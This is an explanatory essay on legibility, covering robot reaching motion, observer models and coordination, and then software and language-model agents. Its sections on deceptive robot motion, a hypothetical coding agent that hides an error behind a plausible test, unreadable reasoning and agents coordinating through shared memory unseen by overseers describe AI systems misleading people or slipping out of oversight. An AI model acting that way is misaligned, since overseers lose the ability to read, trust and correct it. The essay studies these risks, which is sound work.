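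2. A **naive observer** assumes that the robot is efficient and infers its goal on that basis.
3. A **legible robot** plans its motion for a naive observer.
4. An **informed observer** knows that the robot is legible and takes this into account.

A robot could also plan for an observer who knows it is signaling, the observer could take that planning into account, and so on without end. Standard legibility stops at the first step, where the robot signals without assuming that the observer knows it. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) explicitly describes this one-sided arrangement, in which the person has expectations about the robot but may have none about its ability to model the person.

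People use similar levels of reasoning with each other. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes these levels in people who teach by demonstration, and notes that such models usually need only a few levels to predict behavior well.

### Three goals and three motions

Suppose the robot may be reaching for a left, middle or right cup, and its hand can bend left, go straight or bend right. The table shows how likely each motion would be if the robot were only being efficient.

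| Goal | Bend left | Straight | Bend right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cup | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Middle cup | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Right cup | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the cups start out equally likely, a naive observer who sees the hand bend left gives the left cup a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.63. After a straight motion, they give the middle cup a probability of 0.6/(0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4), or 0.43.

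For each cup, the legible robot chooses the motion that makes a naive observer most confident that the cup is its goal. It therefore bends left for the left cup, goes straight for the middle one and bends right for the right one. An informed observer who sees it go straight can reason that it would have bent for either of the other cups, and so assign the middle cup a probability of 1.

The robot moves the same way whether or not the observer knows it is signaling. Exaggeration cannot make a reach for a middle cup clearer, but an informed observer can treat the absence of a bend as evidence that the robot is reaching for that cup. To do so, the observer has to know the robot's *policy*, the rule that determines which motion it uses for each goal.

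They also have to know how reliably the robot follows this policy. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use a formula that allows for inconsistent signaling:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\text{motion}\mid\text{goal})\;\propto\;P_{\text{naive}}(\text{goal}\mid\text{motion})^{\alpha}$$

The larger α is, the more consistently the actor picks the clearest motion. The next table applies the formula to the three cups.

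| α | How often the robot bends left for the left cup | Informed observer's probability for the middle cup after a straight motion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.96 |
| No limit | 100% | 1 |

When α is 1, knowing about the signaling adds only 0.03 to the naive observer's 0.43.

Even perfectly consistent signaling may leave the person unable to tell some goals apart. If there were a fourth cup and the robot still had only three motions, at least two cups would have to share a motion. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) makes the general point that choosing the best signal for each goal separately does not guarantee a plan that distinguishes all the goals.

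The person could learn the policy from an explanation of a sentence or two, or work it out by watching where the hand ends up. Suppose they first think the robot is equally likely to be efficient or perfectly legible. If the hand bends left and picks up the left cup, the odds that the robot is legible double, because a legible robot would always move that way and an efficient one would do so half the time. After two such reaches to each outer cup and a straight one to the middle cup, the person would be 96% sure that the robot was signaling.

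### Do people signal, and do they notice signals?

In an experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, 59 people moved across a grid toward one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did on the task. The partner would see their moves but hadn't been told the goal. For two of the goals, one final approach distinguished the goal better than the other. People showing a partner used the clearer approach in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task (p < .001).

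For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing the goal swerved more often (p = .03). Ho and colleagues suspect that these people were trying to emphasize the last, direct part of the movement. A partner who expected the model's policy might not have understood the swerve.

Another experiment used a grid of colored tiles, where some colors were safe and others took away points. People who were showing a partner which colors were safe revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just crossing the grid. A standard learning algorithm also inferred the values of the colors more accurately from the routes of people who were showing a partner, even though it assumed that they were only doing the task. A learner can therefore benefit from signals without recognizing them as signals, and one-sided modeling relies on the same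 effect.

*Communication in Action* tested human observers on a task of this kind. New participants watched recordings of people who had been showing or doing, then judged which colors were safe. Some participants were told that the person in the recording was trying to communicate, and others were not.

Watching someone who was actually showing the colors raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of about 1.5, while being told to expect communication raised them by a factor of 1.14. The article describes these as increases in accuracy, but they are odds ratios from a logistic regression. Most of the benefit came from the demonstrator's behavior, and the observer's knowledge added a little more.

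Being told to expect communication had a larger effect on confidence, raising people's ratings by 3.57 points, about as much as watching a real attempt to communicate did (3.34 points). The experiment found no sign that the extra confidence was limited to recordings of people who really were communicating, so some of it may have been misplaced.

There is less evidence that people take this extra step with a robot. At the tea counter, people gave nearly the same answers for the legible and predictable programs when asked whether the robot reasoned about helping them. Still, some recognized that the robot was changing its motion to make it clearer which cup it was reaching for, and one told Dragan and colleagues that the robot almost seemed to be pointing at the cup. Most of the benefit probably didn't depend on this recognition, since nearly everyone identified the cup sooner with legible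 motion.

### When the observer expects signals that aren't there

Suppose, in the three-cup example, a person who starts fetching ingredients early saves 2 seconds if they guess the right cup and loses 4 if they guess the wrong one. They should start early only if they are more than two-thirds sure of their guess. A naive observer is never that sure after seeing only the first motion, so they wait.

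| Robot | What the observer assumes | Average time saved (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Legible | 2 |
| Legible | Efficient | 0 |
| Efficient | Efficient | 0 |
| Efficient | Legible | −0.8 |

Someone who mistakes an efficient robot for a legible one makes the same best guess as a naive observer, and is right 53% of the time. Unlike the naive observer, they feel certain and act on the guess, so they lose time on average.

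Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this ranking holds in general when the person and the robot want the same outcome. They study the reverse situation, in which a person acts and a robot infers what the person wants. First, when the person is teaching, a robot that recognizes this does at least as well as one that assumes the person is only doing the task. Second, a robot that makes that assumption does at least as well when the person teaches as when the person doesn't. Third, when the person is only doing the task, the robot's best assumption is the correct one. Expecting teaching from someone who isn't teaching is therefore never better than the other combinations, and it can be worse than all of them.

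The proof applies to a person watching a robot only if the person draws the best possible conclusion from whatever they assume, which is hard to do while filling tea orders.

Milli and Dragan also tested the idea on real demonstrations from the colored-tile experiment. As expected, a robot that assumed people were teaching did badly with people who were only doing the task. Even with people who had been asked to teach, it did slightly worse than a robot that assumed they were only doing the task, but the difference was not significant.

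One reason is that people teach inconsistently. Only 70% of the people in the teaching group fit the teaching model better than the efficiency model. In simulations with this mix, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. Milli and Dragan note that this explains only part of the result, since a robot with 90% accuracy would still have outperformed the other one.

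A designer can make a robot signal more consistently than people do. But a person who works beside several robots, or with one whose software changes, may not know whether a given robot is signaling. It is safer for that person to assume only that the robot is moving efficiently, though they then learn less from each movement.

### When the person signals and the robot interprets

Some researchers want robots to take the extra step when interpreting people. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) pair a person who acts *pedagogically*, choosing actions that teach the robot what they want, with a robot that interprets those actions *pragmatically*, as chosen to teach.

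Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show what this can add in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, a person and a robot each have one more block to place to finish one of two block structures. Structure A needs both blocks at the side. Structure B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person puts a block at the side.

A naive robot reasons that everyone building A would do this, and so would half the people building B. If it initially gave A a probability of $b$, it now gives A a probability of

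$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.2$, this is only one-third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong structure. The person could not have prevented the error, because putting their own block on top would have been even stronger evidence for B.

A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that move makes no sense for A. It therefore infers that a block at the side means A, however unlikely A seemed at first. Signaling B this way would also take no extra effort, since the person can build B in either order.

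Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots give people more control, even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. The example supports this for someone who wants A. But a person who wants B and hasn't thought about signaling might put the side block down first, and the pragmatic robot would then build A.

This mistake is most likely when the robot's initial guess is good. If it starts out 99% sure of B, a person who wants B gains only about 0.02 points by signaling it in one version of the model, compared with 2 points for a correct structure. The perfectly rational person in the proof would still take that small gain, but a real person might see no reason to choose one order over the other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation.

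### Does coordination need common knowledge?

An informed observer knows about the robot's policy, but the robot may not know this. Something is *common knowledge* when both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used this idea to explain how people coordinate without an explicit agreement. Drivers keep to the right because they expect others to, and each prefers to do so as long as the others do. Lewis counts this as a convention only if these expectations and preferences are common knowledge.

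The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows why a very long chain of knowledge may not be enough. Two players have an old plan, which they usually follow, and a new one. Both gain if they switch to the new plan together when conditions favor it, but a player who switches alone loses more than they could have gained. Conditions usually favor the old plan, and only the first player can see when they don't. When that happens, the first player's computer sends a message to the second player's computer, which automatically confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message gets lost.

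Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the first player sends one but gets no reply. Either the message or the reply was lost, and the message is slightly more likely (50.25%), because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. A second player who has received nothing will keep to the old plan, so the first player should too. The same reasoning then applies to a second player who has received one message but no confirmation of the reply, and so on at every later step. If the first player keeps to the old plan whenever conditions favor it, neither player ever switches, no matter how many messages get through.

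The tea counter doesn't have this problem, because the robot will fetch its cup whatever the person does. The person only needs to be sure enough of the robot's goal to make an early start worthwhile. Even in the three-cup example, where the informed observer needs to know the robot's policy, the robot doesn't need to know that they know it. It would move the same way for a naive observer.

If the robot starts to rely on the person knowing that it is signaling, the two need more shared knowledge. The robot might save effort by bending its path so slightly that only someone looking for a signal would notice. It could even use an arbitrary code in which going straight meant the left cup. A regular partner could learn the code, but a newcomer would fetch the wrong tin.

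Lifting a heavy tray together is closer to Rubinstein's game, since neither side should lift alone. But the robot can raise its end slightly, see whether the person does the same, and stop if they don't. Rubinstein's players have to commit without seeing what the other does.

### When the motion is misleading

A robot that can predict what people will infer can also mislead them by choosing a path that makes its real goal seem less probable. Dragan's thesis treats deceptive motion as a generalization of the mathematics of legibility. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa studied how people hide their goals when they move, then developed a way for a robot to do the same. Their experiments suggest that a robot's motion can give people a false idea of its goal.

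Misleading motion usually takes more effort than legible motion. In the earlier two-cup example, a robot reaching for the right-hand cup can move 1 unit to the right first, which makes its path 9% longer. If it moves 1 unit to the left instead, the person thinks there is a 77% chance that it is reaching for the left-hand cup, but the path becomes 33% longer. The extra effort gives people some reason to believe what they see, though it won't stop a robot that has enough to gain by misleading them.

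An informed observer is easier to mislead than a naive one. If the robot in the three-cup example bends right on its way to the left cup, a naive observer still gives the left cup a probability of 0.125, while an informed observer who trusts the signal gives it zero.

People can protect themselves by allowing for the possibility of deception, but then they also learn less from honest signals. Suppose there are two cups, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot will deliberately bend toward the wrong one. If the robot bends to the right, they can be at most 80% sure that the right-hand cup is the correct one. If they think deception is as likely as honesty, they learn nothing from the bend.

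The person can't tell whether the signal is honest by studying the bend in the robot's reach more closely, because an honest robot and a deceptive one could begin with the same movement. A record of honest reaches helps only if the robot still has the same aims. The person needs some other reason to trust the robot, such as knowing who programmed it and whether it gains from the person's mistakes. Trust is reasonable when the two work together at a tea counter, because both want the order filled, but a person playing a competitive game against the robot has no such assurance.

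People may also see deception where there is none. The functional planner at the tea counter had no model of the observer, although the researchers had picked its least legible paths. One participant still said the robot had "tricked me", and another thought it had its own agenda. A couple of people rated this planner the most intelligent of the three.

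## Does the idea extend to software agents?

A *software agent* is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps by editing files, running commands or sending messages. It has no arm to watch, but people who work with it still need to know what it is about to do, and in principle it could choose actions that make this clear. Researchers have hardly tested the idea, partly because "legibility" usually means something else in discussions of AI agents.

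### Action and explanation

A robot's reaching motion is legible if people can infer its goal while the arm is still moving. Recent policy documents on AI agents mostly use "legibility" for explanations, such as logs or summaries, that let people understand an agent's plans, tool choices and reasoning. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions that affect them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, are also concerned with whether overseers can read agents' messages and written reasoning. Even some roboticists now use the word this way. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) defines legibility as how correctly people interpret a message the robot gives before it acts.

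Keeping a log and acting legibly are separate properties. An agent could keep a perfect log of 300 commands even though the first 50 gave no hint of its goal, or it could keep no log but work in an order that made each next step obvious. A log helps people who arrive after something has gone wrong, while legible action helps only those watching at the time. However, legible action doesn't rely on the agent describing itself accurately, and Reid and colleagues warn that a readable justification may not match the agent's actual reasoning. Actions can also mislead people, as deceptive robot motion does.

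### A legible first step

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that an online shop's checkout fails for some customers. The developer can imagine three repairs, which they consider equally likely: correcting the rule for expired discount codes, upgrading the payment software, and replacing the whole checkout program. The next table gives made-up probabilities that an efficient agent would start each repair with a particular action.

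| First action | Correct the discount rule | Upgrade the payment software | Replace the checkout program | Developer's probability for the discount rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the checkout code | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Write a test that uses an expired code | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Opening the code is the efficient way to start almost any repair, so the developer learns very little from it about which repair the agent intends. Writing the test first, a short program that reproduces the fault, may take slightly longer, but it lets the developer easily see that the agent is targeting the discount rule. If the agent has misunderstood the problem, the developer can delete the test and lose only a minute.

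Nearly everything a coding agent does is text, and the test is partly an explanation because the developer has to read it. Unlike an announced plan, which the agent may not follow, the test also does part of the job, and the developer can run it to see whether the fault is real.

Sometimes the agent only has to reorder its work. Faria and colleagues give the example of two partners building a cabinet. If one collects all the pieces of the frame before assembling anything, the other can see that the frame is taken care of and start on the drawers.

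The developer's list may still omit the agent's real goal. An agent that planned to hide the error message without repairing the fault might write the same test. The developer would then be 80% sure of the wrong plan, much like the person who hadn't considered that the sponge might be the tea robot's goal.

### What software work may lack

Legible reaching depends on a shared sense of efficiency. People know roughly how far a hand should travel to a cup, but not what counts as a detour for a program that can read 500 files in seconds. A language-model agent may also fail to act sensibly on information it has. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents in simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated what the agents represented about their situation and the value of each action, and found that this information was often more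 reliable than the agents' behavior. An observer who assumes that every action is a sensible step toward the agent's goal could therefore infer the wrong goal.

At the tea counter, the observer can also see the possible goals. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the observer is a language model that has to identify a planned arrangement of blocks from a few actions. In one case, it narrowed 21 possible goals to eight after a single action, but its answer was wrong. In another, it identified the goal correctly after three actions built a stack that appeared in one of the listed goals. The developer's problem is harder because nobody has listed the possible repairs.

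A coding agent may work with no one watching. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers reviewing finished work mostly skimmed it. They relied on the agent's plan to understand what it had done and on test results to judge whether the code was correct. A legibility score that gives more weight to early moments would therefore suit these developers poorly.

The reward that Faria and colleagues gave their legible leader might suit them better. It scores each action by how strongly that action alone suggests the goal, regardless of what came before:

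$$r_{\text{leg}}(x,a)=P(\text{goal}\mid x,a)$$

Here $x$ is the current situation and $a$ is the action. An agent trained this way would try to make every step informative, which could help a developer who glances at the screen only now and then.

The developer may still look too late. Suppose the agent writes its revealing test 30 seconds before it changes the shop's live database, and the developer looks once every ten minutes. If the timing is random, the developer has only a 5% chance of looking during those 30 seconds. The agent can solve this by pausing before any change that is hard to undo. Asking after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control", as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

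But once the agent has paused, it could tell the developer what it plans to do. Legible motion helps most when a robot has no other way to communicate, whereas a software agent can nearly always send a message. Legible action would still help when the developer has too many messages to read or has reason to doubt them.

### Chess partners that can take over

Chess programs provide some of the most direct evidence that software can make its work easier for a partner to continue. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), which predates the current generation of language-model agents, paired strong programs with weak ones. A coin toss before each move decided which partner would play it, and the two could not consult. The weak partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players. The paper mostly used a version that imitates players at about the 20th percentile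 on a large chess site.

The researchers built three strong programs to work with Maia. Each of them, when paired with Maia, beat a team of Maia and Leela, an open-source version of the superhuman program AlphaZero. The most successful one considered who might make each of the next two moves and how that player would probably respond. Its team scored 66.5%, counting a draw as half a win. The same program scored only 14% when it played alone against Leela in ordinary chess.

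The program made slightly worse moves, but its partner's moves improved by more. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each player's average move lowered its team's chance of winning.

| Team | Strong player's moves | Maia's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Partner-aware program | 1.37 | 3.37 |
| Leela | 1.16 | 4.21 |

The trade resembles a robot taking a slightly longer path so that its partner can do better. But Maia did not have to infer the program's plan, and it might have played better because the positions were easier. Hamade and colleagues call an action interpretable if a weaker agent can follow it up effectively, which is a broader idea than legibility.

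The programs also won partly by setting traps for the weak player on the other team. After the most successful program moved, the opposing Maia's next move lost its team about 1.4 points more than it otherwise would have. In a second version of the game, the strong partner chose only which type of piece to move, and Maia chose the move. The best program in that version scored 60%, although its choices made its own partner play slightly worse than Maia would have played alone.

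The approach also depends on having a suitable model of the partner. When the most successful program partnered with 23 versions of Maia, each imitating a different person, it used a general model of players at a similar level. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it was still significantly ahead with 18 of the 23. When the partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, about as strong as Maia but with a very different style, the programs designed for Maia lost. No human players took part, so the experiments don't show whether people would find these programs easier to work with.

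### Do people read an AI partner's actions?

Exchanging messages with an AI may help people cooperate with it when its actions alone do not. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The AI behaved in much the same way in every condition, but people sustained cooperation with it only when they could exchange messages. One exchange was enough, and people then cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human partner.

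Participants may have recognized that the AI was cooperative and taken advantage of it, since they often defected against an AI that began by cooperating. The researchers did not ask them what they expected the AI to do, so the experiment can't show whether they misunderstood its moves or deliberately exploited it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can infer a current language-model agent's goal from watching its actions alone. Researchers have done more work on whether agents can infer people's goals, but success at this doesn't necessarily make an agent's own goals clear to people. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models tried to identify goals that a person had not told a robot. On one planning problem, the best model found 75% of the hidden parts of the goal, though a model could find most parts and still get the complete answer wrong. *Theory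 of Mind in Action* (2025) had language-model agents infer what a person wanted in a shared task, and one version chose the best action somewhat more often than human participants did.

### The case for teaching people about the AI

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt et al., 2025) argues that AI should help people build a better mental model of it. The paper proposes *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model explains itself over a long conversation, tracks what the person knows and where they are confused, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question. Like one-sided modeling, this requires the machine to model the person, but the purpose is to improve the person's model of the machine. Agentic interpretability is more ambitious than model reconciliation, which explains only enough for a plan to make sense.

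Kim and colleagues argue that people lose out if they only ever see behavior arranged to suit their existing ideas. A developer who sees a clear first step knows what the agent will probably do next, but not how it will handle a different fault. People who don't learn how these systems behave may fall further behind as the systems improve, and Kim and colleagues expect this to be worst for those without technical training. They also point out that a system may use concepts that no human has learned, and cite work in which chess grandmasters learned new ideas from AlphaZero. Legible action can't easily convey a goal that the observer has no concept for.

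One proposed test of understanding is to ask people to predict the system's behavior in new cases. For example, someone might learn through conversation that a model rates flowery answers highly, then predict which of several new answers it would rate highly. At the tea counter, by contrast, people had to identify only the robot's current goal.

The paper acknowledges that a deceptive model could use the conversation to mislead people, and that even a cooperative one may not know why it behaves as it does. It therefore suggests that inspecting a model's internal workings may be better for high-stakes safety. The conversation is also hard to evaluate, because the person's replies become part of the method and no two people will have the same exchange. The paper describes possible uses but reports no experiment showing that people understand models better afterward.

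Teaching also takes time, which the developers who skimmed their agents' work were trying to save. It makes more sense for a system that someone will use for years, or whose mistakes would be serious. For a single routine repair, a revealing first step may be enough.

### When agents develop their own shorthand

Both approaches become harder when agents work mainly with one another. Reid and colleagues describe a risk they call *legibility collapse*, in which agents gradually move from ordinary language to more efficient formats that people can't read without special tools. This can happen without any agent trying to hide anything, because compressed messages save effort and shorthand that happens to work can become the norm. When agents from many organizations meet on the open internet, nobody is responsible for keeping their messages readable. Reid and colleagues credit the underlying argument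 to a 2025 paper by Schroeder de Witt, which holds that the conventions that make agents efficient also make them harder for people to follow.

Efficient motion helps people read a robot's reach, but efficient communication among software agents may favor conventions that people don't share. Keeping messages readable would then make the agents less efficient, as legible motion does for a robot. A single system's reasoning can also become hard to read. Reid and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for its language model Fable 5 discusses a tendency to produce unreadable reasoning after training to improve its performance.

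Experiments have shown that agents form conventions, but they have not yet shown that people lose the ability to read them. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language models playing simple games could send one another numbers. When the researchers told them to communicate, all four models settled on a small set of signals, and repeated play strengthened this tendency. But many of the numbers came from the games' payoffs, so a person who knew the rules might be able to work out what they meant.

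Agents can also coordinate through channels that their overseers don't think to check. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a place to store their work but did not tell them that any other agent existed. Some nevertheless read and used a partner's intermediate results. The models differed greatly in whether they stored such results. Gemini 3.7 Flash never did in 100 simulated worlds, Claude Sonnet 5 did in 9 of 50, and GPT-5 nano always did. The experiment doesn't establish that the agents intended to coordinate, and the stored results may have been readable. But an overseer who read only the agents' messages would not have seen that one agent was using another's results.

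Reid and colleagues suggest requiring agents to attach a readable justification whenever they hand over work in a format that people can't follow. They leave open whether people need to understand every action or whether tools could translate the agents' records when someone needs to check them.
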